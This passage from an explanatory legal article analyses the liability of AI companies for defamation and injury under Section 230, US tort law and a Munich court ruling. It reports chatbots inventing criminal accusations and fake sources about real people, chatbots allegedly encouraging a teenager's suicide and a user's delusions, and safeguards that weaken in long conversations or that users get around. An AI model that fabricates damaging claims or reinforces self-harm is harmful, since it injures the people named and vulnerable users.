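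The obstacle is specific to securities and would not affect a claim over a false accusation or a sexual image. The March ruling on Section 230 may therefore still influence other judges, although a trial court's decision does not bind them. The post on Goldman's blog suggests the ruling could be read to mean that Section 230 does not cover anything new that a model writes, as opposed to text it copies from a user or a source. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) says that the judge reached his conclusion "relatively easily" and that company boards should take notice.

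### Moderating and recommending with AI

A company does not lose its protection merely because it uses AI. Crowell & Moring reports that in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (December 2024), the federal court in San Francisco held that X was still immune when it used AI to moderate content, and found no authority for the opposite view. This fits the purpose of the statute, because Congress wanted to protect the removal of users' posts, including removal by a guard model. The ruling does not settle whether a company is immune for a post that the same kind of model wrote.

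Courts disagree about whether Section 230 covers software that recommends posts. In 2019, a federal appeals court in New York held that Facebook was immune from claims over algorithms that suggested content from the militant group Hamas to users, and the Ninth Circuit protected similar features on the discussion site that Seeborg later cited. Another appeals court protected Meta's recommendations in *M.P. v. Meta* in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision. A New York state court reached the same conclusion later that year.

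The main ruling on the other side is *Anderson v. TikTok*, from 2024. A child died after TikTok recommended a video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's personalised feed fell outside Section 230's immunity, even though a user had made the video. In August 2026, a New Mexico trial court also refused to protect Meta's algorithms and engagement features, according to a second Crowell & Moring note.

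This disagreement matters less for answers that a model composes than for AI products that choose or rank existing material, such as a chatbot that recommends videos. If even a selection of other people's videos can count as TikTok's own product, a model's answer can almost certainly count as the company's own. The courts that protect recommendations do so because the recommended posts came from users, and a chatbot's answer usually does not.

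A company that presents its model's output as its own expression might gain free speech protection under the First Amendment, but it weakens its argument under Section 230 that someone else provided the output. Crowell & Moring warns that features that add to users' content could end up with neither protection.

### Why a company may have to go to trial before it can appeal

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit's decision in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026) made Section 230 less useful for getting out of lawsuits. The case combines thousands of claims that Facebook and Instagram addict young users and fail to protect them from harmful content. The trial judge had held that Section 230 barred only some of the claims, and Meta wanted to appeal immediately.

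Federal courts normally allow an appeal only after a final judgment. A narrow exception covers orders that conclusively settle an important question, separate from the merits, that an appeals court could not effectively review later. Orders denying immunity to government officials can qualify, because that immunity is meant to spare them a trial. Meta argued that Section 230 works the same way.

The three judges disagreed, holding that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. If the trial judge wrongly rejects the defence, an appeals court can correct the error after the trial. They noted that when Congress wants to protect somebody from being sued, it writes that into the statute, as it has for certain medical products used in public health emergencies. The federal appeals court in Denver had reached the same conclusion in 2016, and no other appeals court had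 directly decided the question.

This reasoning is a sound reading of the text, but it is hard to reconcile with the court's past language. In *Carafano*, the Ninth Circuit referred to "immunity from suit", and in *Roommates.com* it said that the statute should protect websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". The 2026 judges replied that earlier panels had used the word "immunity" loosely and had never considered this question.

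In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, a comment for the digital rights group EFF, Cope (2026) objects that smaller services, unlike Meta, cannot afford a long case. Cope expects them to remove more user speech to avoid the risk. Trial judges can still dismiss weak claims at the start, as Seeborg did in *Suddeth*. They can also permit an early appeal, though the judge in Meta's case had earlier refused its request for one. The ruling therefore hurts platforms most when the judge rejects the defence or wants more facts first.

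Cases about generative AI are likely to be of that kind, because the defence depends on who supplied the harmful words. A plaintiff who plausibly alleges that the model supplied them may obtain the company's records and reach a trial before any appeals court considers Section 230. Many companies would rather settle, which may delay the appellate rulings that would clarify the law.

### Five outputs under the material contribution test

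Suppose a blogger falsely writes that an accountant named Ann Hale stole from a charity, and a newspaper correctly reports that auditors found she stole nothing. The table applies the test to five things a chatbot might produce. No appeals court has decided any of these cases for a generative model, so the last column is a prediction.

| Output | Source of the false accusation | Section 230 defence |
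|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation from the blog | Blogger | Strong |
| Accurate summary of the blog in new words | Blogger | Fairly strong, but contested |
| Summary of the newspaper article that drops "not" | Model | Weak |
| Invented theft, in answer to "Who is Ann Hale?" | Model | Very weak |
| Accusation that the user told the chatbot to write | User | Strong for the user's claim, weak for additions |

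The quotation is close to the search extracts in *O'Kroley*. The blogger wrote the libel and put it online, and the chatbot repeated it. The defence would be weaker if the model had memorised the sentence from a private email in its training data. The Ninth Circuit held in an earlier case about an email newsletter, discussed in *Roommates.com*, that an editor might lose immunity by publishing a message its author had not offered for publication.

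In the accurate summary, the model chose the words, but everything defamatory in them came from the blogger. Under *Roommates.com*, rewording should matter no more than trimming for length. But the company's model created the new sentence, and on the broad reading of *Bouck*, Section 230 does not protect any new text. Crowell & Moring lists summaries of user reviews among the outputs that courts may treat as new content. The material contribution test gives the company the better argument, but it could still lose. Its argument would be weaker if the summary did not name the blog as its source and presented the theft as an established fact.

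The garbled summary closely resembles the Ninth Circuit's example of an editor who deletes the word "not". The newspaper's article was true, but the model's error made the summary libellous. The court's example involved a human editor, and nobody at the AI company intended the change, but Section 230's definition of an information content provider does not mention intent. Defamation law determines whether the company was at fault.

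A company has almost no basis for claiming Section 230 protection when its model invents an accusation of theft. Neither the user nor any website supplied the accusation, so the company is the only possible provider. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges roughly this in a lawsuit against Google.

The dictated libel resembles *Carafano* if the chatbot only repeats or tidies up the user's sentence, because the user invented the accusation and can be sued for it. But users usually ask a chatbot for more. If the user types one line and the chatbot returns a full article with a date, an amount and a quotation from a fictitious witness, those details came from the model, as the promise of steady income did in the Reuters test. A court could hold the company immune for the original accusation but not for the details, although it would be difficult to separate the damage each caused.

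### Proposals to exclude AI from the statute

Congress could settle much of this by amending Section 230. In 2023, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have made clear that the statute does not apply to generative AI. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Henderson and colleagues note that the proposal can support either side. Its sponsors presented it as a clarification, but a company could argue that Congress would not need to exclude AI unless the statute already covered it. That argument is weak because legislators often propose bills to remove doubt.

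Reason opposes a blanket exclusion, arguing that it would expose companies to claims even when a user had caused the harm, and that small companies might withdraw useful products. The five examples partly support this objection. An exclusion would probably change little for the invented accusation, since the company already has almost no defence. It would matter most for the exact quotation and the dictated libel, where a search engine or a word processor would do much the same thing and its maker would face little risk. A narrower bill could exclude only content that the model contributed, but that would largely repeat the material contribution test and leave courts with the same disputes about who supplied what.

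## When is a company liable for false statements its model makes about people?

A company without Section 230 protection can still win a defamation case, because the plaintiff still has to prove defamation. Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation, and libel is its written form. Definitions vary slightly among US states, but a plaintiff generally has to show that the statement reached somebody else, that a reader could take it as a damaging fact about the plaintiff, that the defendant was at fault, and that harm followed. Courts developed these requirements for statements that people wrote, and each is harder to apply to a model's output.

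### What the plaintiff has to prove

Publication means communicating the statement to at least one person other than its subject. A newspaper prints the same article for all its readers, and courts presume that somebody read it. A chatbot generates a new answer for each user, so people who find a false accusation by asking about themselves have not shown that anyone else received it. The best evidence of whether anyone else did is in the company's records, which plaintiffs usually cannot see until the case is under way.

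A reader must also be able to take the statement as fact. Companies warn users that chatbots make mistakes, and then argue in court that a sensible user would not believe an accusation without checking it.

The required degree of fault depends on the plaintiff. A private person usually has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A public figure has to prove actual malice, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. If the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff must prove that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. But nobody at an AI company writes the model's answers, and usually nobody there reads them before the user does. The staff know that the model makes mistakes, but they don't know that a particular statement is false.

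Harm can include lost business, a damaged reputation or emotional distress. Some states, including Delaware, do not require proof of financial loss for certain kinds of accusation. If only one user read the answer and that user did not believe it, there may be no harm.

### Why OpenAI won in Georgia

Mark Walters hosts a US radio show about gun rights. Fred Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation that both men had ties to. The answer included a false claim that Walters had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted the company summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide.

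Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), explains that ChatGPT had told Riehl, a user, that it could not access the internet and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date, which was before the lawsuit he was asking about. Riehl had also seen OpenAI's general warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invents things. The judge concluded that "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" would not have taken the answer as fact.

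This part of the ruling depends heavily on who asked the question. Riehl was on the foundation's board and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant may have no reason to doubt the answer and no easy way to check it.

Walters also failed to prove fault. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the judge's reasoning. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would make false statements. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. As a public figure, Walters had to prove actual malice, but OpenAI's expert described the company's efforts against errors as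 "industry-leading" and Walters did not dispute this.

According to the post on Goldman's blog, a leading company usually meets its industry's standard because it helps set that standard, while smaller companies may not meet it. A better-prepared plaintiff could compare the defendant's safeguards with its competitors', as the Reuters reporters did by giving several image generators the same requests.

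Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage. He could not get punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

### Why Google could not end the Delaware case early

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court recounts the activist Robby Starbuck's allegations that he complained to Google several times before he sued. The court had to accept these allegations as true at that stage. In December 2023, he posted on X that Google's chatbot Bard was spreading false information about him, including that he was linked to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him that day, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He posted another complaint that month, after Google had combined Bard with its newer Gemini. Google's legal department then received letters from him dated 31 July and 12 August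 2025.

The lawsuit concerns 22 outputs that Google's AI tools produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025, after both letters. Nine described invented sexual misconduct, six described invented criminal charges, convictions or restraining orders, and four placed Starbuck at the January 2021 US Capitol riot. The other three accused him of abuse or of lying about military service. Starbuck alleges that the tools also made up sources for the statements. Google does not contend that any of the 22 statements is true.

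Google asked the court to dismiss the case for lack of publication, actual malice and damages. It assumed, for this motion only, that an AI output "can be defamatory". The court therefore took no position on that question when it refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026.

As evidence of publication, Starbuck cited his children, his colleagues and two people who had asked him about the accusations. He also cited output from Google's AI stating that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. Google objected that he was relying on the same tools he said constantly made things up. The court accepted the figure for now because a claim in Delaware needs only a possibility of success at this stage, a lower standard than in federal courts. The figure is weak evidence, since a language model can generate a precise number without access to any records. Google's usage records would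 be much better evidence.

The same caution applies to Starbuck's claim that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. His letters may be stronger evidence of actual malice, because the court thought the letters might have identified the same 22 claims and reached employees who could have corrected those claims. But neither side had filed the letters, so the court record doesn't show what they contain. If the letters covered different accusations, Starbuck will find it harder to prove that Google knew the later ones were false.

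Like OpenAI, Google relied on its warnings to users. Starbuck's complaint did not mention the warnings and Google had not filed them as an exhibit, so the court could not determine what they said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read the accusations had seen them. It left the issue until both sides had gathered evidence. It also noted that a claim in Delaware does not require the recipient to believe the statement, so a reader as sceptical as Riehl would not necessarily defeat it.

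| | *Walters v. OpenAI* | *Starbuck v. Google* |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | After the parties gathered evidence | Before they gathered evidence |
| Known or alleged readers | One journalist | Children, colleagues and other users |
| Warnings | Proved to have reached the reader | Not yet in evidence |
| Complaints before the disputed outputs | None shown | Several alleged |
| Harm | None, as Walters admitted | Fear and distress alleged |
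| Result | OpenAI won | Case continues |

Much of the contrast arises because the rulings came at different stages. Like Starbuck, Walters succeeded at the start, when Judge Cason refused to dismiss his case in January 2024, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reports. Starbuck could still lose as Walters did if the evidence shows prominent warnings, few readers and a serious effort to correct the errors, but his earlier complaints give him a better argument on fault than Walters had.

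### A business that can count its lost sales

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says it has the evidence of harm that Walters lacked. It is suing Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates above its search results. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers told them that, according to Google, the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. No government had ever sued the company. It alleges that the pages Google cited did not contain the claim.

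One customer cancelled a contract worth $150,000, according to the complaint. Wolf River estimated its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones because of these losses and because the company is apparently not a public figure. If it is not, it will probably have to prove only negligence. It would still need to provide evidence about reasonable precautions, which Walters failed to do, and prove that the overviews caused the cancellations.

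The courts have so far dealt mostly with where to hear the case. Google tried to move it to a federal court but missed a 30-day deadline, and on 9 January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state courts. By early December, no court appears to have ruled on Google's liability.

### Why a Munich court treated an AI Overview as Google's own statement

A German court has gone further than any of these US rulings. Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making a series of false claims about a publishing house and its subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The official German text, LG München I (2026), dates the ruling to 28 May. Some accounts date it to June, probably because an early Reuters report, Foo's *Google to appeal German court ruling*, put it on Thursday 11 June.

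In January 2026, a search for the publisher's name together with the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices. It listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do. A second search a few days later produced a similar text. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that was about other companies and did not mention the publishers.

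German courts normally hold a search engine responsible for other people's pages only after somebody has pointed out an obvious violation. This is partly because people need search engines to find information online, and partly because the operator has no contact with the sites it lists. Google argued that the same rule should cover AI Overviews.

The Munich court disagreed because the overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google alone controlled the system that produced it. People could use the internet well without AI Overviews, and Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. The court also reasoned that if it ruled the other way, the publishers could not sue the linked sites over claims those sites had never made, and Google would escape liability unless the violation was obvious. Because the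 text was Google's own, the court also refused Google the EU hosting exemption, which covers content that others supply.

Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the author of a false statement is still responsible even if readers could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, because many people read only the headline. The overview contained no hint that it might be wrong. The court also said the feature would be much less useful if people had to verify every answer.

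This approach to general warnings is better than treating them as a complete defence, because a label that appears on every answer gives the reader no particular reason to doubt the false ones. In Walters's case, Riehl received more specific warnings that ChatGPT could not open the document it was supposed to be summarising. As the post on Eric Goldman's blog points out, few lawsuits of this kind could succeed if general warnings were always enough.

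The publishers also had an easier task than a US plaintiff. They wanted an injunction rather than damages, and the court did not examine whether anybody at Google had been careless. Google had to prove that the most damaging factual claims were true, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. The court gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual because an algorithm had produced the text, so it did not express anyone's convictions. The publishers did lose on some points, including the statement that they worked with a debt collector. That statement was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers had not shown that it was false.

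Google told The Decoder that the overwhelming majority of its AI Overviews are accurate and that they are designed to reflect information on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Foo (2026) reports in *Google to challenge German ruling* that the company will appeal and says the case concerns "specific and narrow errors". A high overall accuracy rate might help Google show reasonable care in a US negligence case, but it is not a defense against an order to stop repeating particular false claims. There appears to be no decision on the appeal yet.

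Other German courts have not settled the matter. According to PPC Land, a Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that Google could be liable for a false AI overview, but found that the overview in that case was not false when read in full. On 1 June 2026, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Grünecker, explains that the Berlin judges saw the summaries as information from other websites, not as the operator's own commercial communication. The two courts applied different areas of law, so their results are compatible, but they disagree about how users understand such summaries.

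### What a company has to do after a complaint

A company whose model produces a libel cannot delete it the way a social network deletes a post, because the model may generate the same claim again for the next user. The Munich publishers emailed Google a legal warning on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

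Google later told the court that a revision through machine learning had removed the disputed text. New overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The court still granted the injunction, because Google had not formally promised to pay a penalty for any repetition and could not rule out that the claims would return.

The court suggested that a company might have to check its model's output only after a complaint, but would then have to compare the disputed text with its sources even if the violation was not obvious. Grünecker thinks this may matter more to search companies than the ruling on whose statement it was. In the US, a complaint matters mainly as evidence of fault, since a company that knows about a false claim and lets it continue is closer to actual malice. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes a case that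 may test this. James Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that an AI Overview stated in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence, and that another repeated the claim in June 2026, long after he had told Google it was wrong. In September, a federal judge in Illinois allowed part of his case to proceed.

Suppose Ann Hale, the accountant from the earlier examples, complains that a chatbot keeps accusing her of stealing from a charity. The company could use a name filter, ordinary code that blocks any answer containing her name. This is quick and reliable, but it would also block the newspaper's report that auditors had cleared her, and answers about everyone else called Ann Hale. It would miss an answer that called her "the charity's accountant". People could also use name filters to hide true criticism. According to PPC Land, German businesses already use EU complaint procedures systematically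 to remove online reviews. A name filter therefore makes most sense as a temporary measure while the company investigates.

Retraining could make the accusation less likely without removing correct information about her. But it takes longer and doesn't guarantee a fix, because the false claim might return when questions are worded differently, as erased concepts did in image generators. Retraining may also not help much when the error comes from combining web pages, as it did in Munich. The company would have to test every new model for the accusation.

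An output check looks for support in the sources before the user sees the answer. It seems the best of the three for AI search, because it could have caught the Munich claims and, if the allegations are correct, the ones about Wolf River. It would not help if the source was false, as the blog about Hale was, and it might accept a true article about someone else with the same name. A chatbot that answers from its training alone has no sources to check against. The company could make it search for a source before accusing a named person of anything serious, and withhold the accusation if it finds none. This would block some true statements, though probably far fewer than a name filter would.

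The company could also add Hale's complaint to a guard model's written policy, with an instruction to block claims that she stole and allow reports that she did not. This rule would cover only one known accusation. The 22 outputs in Starbuck's case included many different accusations, so a list of past complaints would not be enough for someone in his position.

A few clean answers do not prove that a model has stopped repeating a false accusation. If the accusation still appears in 1 of every 1,000 answers, and the answers are independent, the company has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of missing it in 100 tests. The company would need about 3,000 clean answers to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. It would also have to vary the questions. The Munich overviews appeared when someone searched for the publisher's name with the word "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete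 suggested.

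## When does a failed safeguard make a company liable for injury?

People also sue AI companies over deaths, violence and mental illness that they blame on a chatbot. These plaintiffs mostly rely on negligence and product liability, the same law that applies to a badly designed ladder. They argue that the company should have built better guardrails or warned people that its guardrails could fail.

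### What a plaintiff has to prove

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a user that two medicines are safe to take together, and the combination puts the user in hospital. The user could make three kinds of claim.

| Claim | What the user has to show |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed the user a duty of care and took less care than a reasonable company would |
| Design defect | The chatbot is a product, and a flaw in its design made it unreasonably dangerous |
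| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a danger that users would not expect, and did not warn them adequately |

For each claim, the user also has to prove causation, meaning that the company's failure led to the injury.

Negligence depends on the company's conduct, so a company that tested its medical answers thoroughly may not be liable for a wrong one. Mark Walters lost his defamation case against OpenAI partly because he offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done, and plaintiffs in injury cases need the same kind of evidence.

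Liability for a design defect is usually strict, so a company can be liable even if it was careful. Some courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Others weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and the plaintiff normally has to identify a safer design that was feasible at the time. Under California's version of this test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

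A safer design has to prevent the injury without making the product useless. Anthropic's prototype classifiers, which refused almost half of ordinary traffic, would be a poor example to offer a court. The later version, which added very few refusals, would be much better.

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that generative models may not fit this analysis, because nobody programs their specific outputs. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses certain words. But a plaintiff doesn't have to explain why a model produced a response to show that an output filter would have blocked it, or that the company could have ended the conversation. Testers can measure the effect of such safeguards without knowing how the model works internally.

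Causation is often harder to prove. The user in the example might have found the same bad advice on a website, or ignored a warning. Courts have also traditionally treated a suicide or a crime as the act of the person who committed it. That act can relieve a company of responsibility unless the company should have foreseen it.

### How a Florida judge applied these rules to Character.AI

The first ruling on such claims against a chatbot company came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell, died by suicide in 2024. She alleges that he became addicted to the app Character.AI and fell in love with a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of Garcia's claims proceed, without yet testing whether the allegations were true.

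Character Technologies argued that its chatbot was a service, not a product. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, so people injured by following a book's bad advice can rarely sue the publisher under product liability law. Judge Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not to the extent that they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

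In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman calls this distinction "completely nonsensical", arguing that nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection is fair for refusal training, whose failures consist entirely of words. The distinction works better for age checks and account monitoring, which a court can assess without judging any particular sentence. An output filter falls in between because it is a separate program, but all it does is evaluate text.

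Goldman also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring them. A month later, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, so the argument is now too broad.

Judge Conway found that the companies had a duty of care under negligence law because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. On the failure-to-warn claim, she accepted Garcia's statement that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. Goldman asks whether Garcia would ever have seen a warning, since her son was the one using the app.

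Garcia also sued Google, and the judge let her argue that Google had made a component of a defective product. Goldman fears that this could make any developer strictly liable for whatever deployers build on its model. The ruling is narrower, because it relied on allegations that Google had invented and first built the underlying model and had taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. A developer that sells access to thousands of businesses on standard terms usually has a much weaker connection to any one of their products.

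In July 2025, the judge refused to let the companies appeal early, and they settled with Garcia in January 2026. No jury heard the evidence, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may follow it but don't have to.

### Are a chatbot's words protected speech?

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred the claims, relying on its users' right to receive speech rather than its own right to speak. Goldman points out that this let the company avoid calling itself a publisher, a label that could have hurt it in a defamation case. Judge Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", because the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech.

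Goldman replies that speech means stringing words together, and that the harder question is who is speaking. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that if output had no protection, a government could dictate what chatbots may tell people about marriage or gender. Eugene Volokh compares chatbots to literature. *Romeo and Juliet* portrays teenage suicide romantically, and he doesn't think a jury should decide whether that was unreasonable.

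Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families, answers that chatbot output isn't meant to communicate anyone's thoughts and is "purely a process of statistical correlation". This is a weak reason for denying all protection, because users have an interest in reading an answer however a computer produced it. The comparison with Shakespeare also has a weakness, because a play is the same for everyone in the audience, while a chatbot replies to one person and can keep replying after that person has described a plan to die.

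The law professor Mary Anne Franks argues that calling something speech doesn't settle whether the Constitution protects it. Threats and incitement are speech but aren't protected, and some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. A court could therefore accept that chatbot output is speech and still allow a claim over encouragement aimed at a particular person. It could also allow a claim over a missing age check, which is hardly speech.

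### What the Raine family says the safeguards did

The largest group of cases is in California. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431) in its *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*. The best known is *Raine v. OpenAI*, brought by Matthew and Maria Raine. Their son Adam, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. No court has tested the allegations in the Raines' *First Amended Complaint* (2025).

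The Raines first allege that OpenAI detected the danger and did nothing. Its moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April 2025, yet OpenAI never stopped a conversation. Most flags for rare behaviour are false alarms, so a single flag is weak evidence, but hundreds on one account are much harder to dismiss. The last photograph Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk. If that is correct, the filter probably scored the picture without taking into account the months of conversation before it.

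The Raines also allege that OpenAI tested GPT-4o in the wrong way, relying almost entirely on single prompts before release. They infer this from figures that OpenAI published with GPT-5, which show that GPT-4o had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests but scored 73.5% in conversations with several turns. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones.

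A third allegation concerns the rules OpenAI wrote for its models. In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI told the model to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, it replaced them with an instruction to give users "a space" to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and put it in a section about taking extra care. The Raines describe the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the passage they reproduce covers only content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. In the later rules, OpenAI also told the model to suggest getting help and not to enable self-harm.

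The Raines call the explanation about long conversations a distraction from this change of rules. If the safeguards weakened despite OpenAI's efforts, the company can argue that nobody knew how to build better ones. But if OpenAI withdrew a working rule, the old rule is evidence that a safer design was feasible. The Raines add that OpenAI knew how to make ChatGPT refuse requests, because it already refused those for copyrighted books.

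Refusing to reproduce a book is much simpler than responding to a person in crisis, though, and a flat "I can't answer that" may not be the safest reply. A better candidate for a safer design comes from a group of clinicians, who recommended in September 2025 that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal statement by immediately saying that it is not human and directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis line.

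### OpenAI's answer and the state of the California cases

OpenAI denies that it is responsible for Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, it blamed misuse of ChatGPT and argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's consent. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

OpenAI's argument about misuse seems the weaker of the two. Misuse generally protects a company only if it could not have foreseen the misuse, and OpenAI could easily foresee that some teenagers would use a free chatbot without permission and talk to it about their distress. The referrals are better evidence because they suggest that part of the safeguard worked, and a jury might conclude that one more referral would have made no difference. The Raines would reply that referrals are of little use if the chatbot continues the conversation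 afterwards.

OpenAI also describes ChatGPT as "a software-based service", National Law Review reports. Courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products or services. In 2023, a California state judge rejected a design claim against Facebook because the platform was more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state examined each feature separately to decide whether it was a product. If OpenAI convinces the court that ChatGPT is a service, the strict liability claims will probably fail, but the negligence claims can continue because service providers also have to take reasonable care.

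The coordination order assigns all the cases to a single judge, before and during trial. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order paused the cases, including any challenges to the complaints, until that judge was appointed. By December, Judge Ethan Schulman was handling 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No judge appears to have ruled on the merits of any of them, or on whether ChatGPT is a product.

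Some of the newer cases may be stronger on foreseeability. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents many of the plaintiffs, sued in October on behalf of the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. The family alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. He died in April 2026, eight months after OpenAI wrote publicly that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. OpenAI could hardly argue that it was unaware of the problem by then, though it could still argue that it had taken reasonable steps since its statement.

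*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were not, and some of their evidence is that users can easily get around certain guardrails. A state that sues over misleading claims usually doesn't have to prove that a failed guardrail caused a particular death, which is the hardest thing to prove in the families' cases.

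### When the victim never used the chatbot

People who have never used the app can also be injured when a safeguard fails. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argued it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting. In response to another defence, the widow argued in October 2026 that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

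US law does not generally require people to control what others do or to warn possible victims, but there are exceptions. In 1976, California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens somebody must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A chatbot company isn't a therapist, and it has hundreds of millions of users. But the widow accuses OpenAI of more than standing by. If ChatGPT's answers helped with the planning, she can argue, as Judge Conway reasoned in *Garcia*, that the company created the risk by releasing its product. The outcome may depend on what the gunman told ChatGPT and how clearly his questions revealed a harmful purpose.

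The heirs of Suzanne Adams, who was 83, are suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. They allege that ChatGPT intensified her son's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her before he killed her and himself in Connecticut, Fortune (2025) reports. The son's estate has also sued OpenAI, and in April 2026 a federal judge allowed that suit to proceed alongside the state case (Law360, *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*). If both estates are right, the same failure harmed the user and the person he attacked, but Adams's heirs must also show that OpenAI owed her any duty.

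A company will find it much harder to deny that it foresaw a danger once somebody has reported it. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot fueled his delusions about her. A California judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended for about three weeks, until a further hearing. The order didn't decide whether OpenAI was liable, but it shows that a court can require a specific safeguard before anyone has proved a claim, at least when the potential victim and the account are both known.

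### When is a safeguard worth its cost?

Reasonable care does not mean preventing every injury. Courts and lawyers often explain it with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. In a version adapted to safeguards, a company is negligent if it leaves out one for which:

cost < (p₀ − p₁) × L

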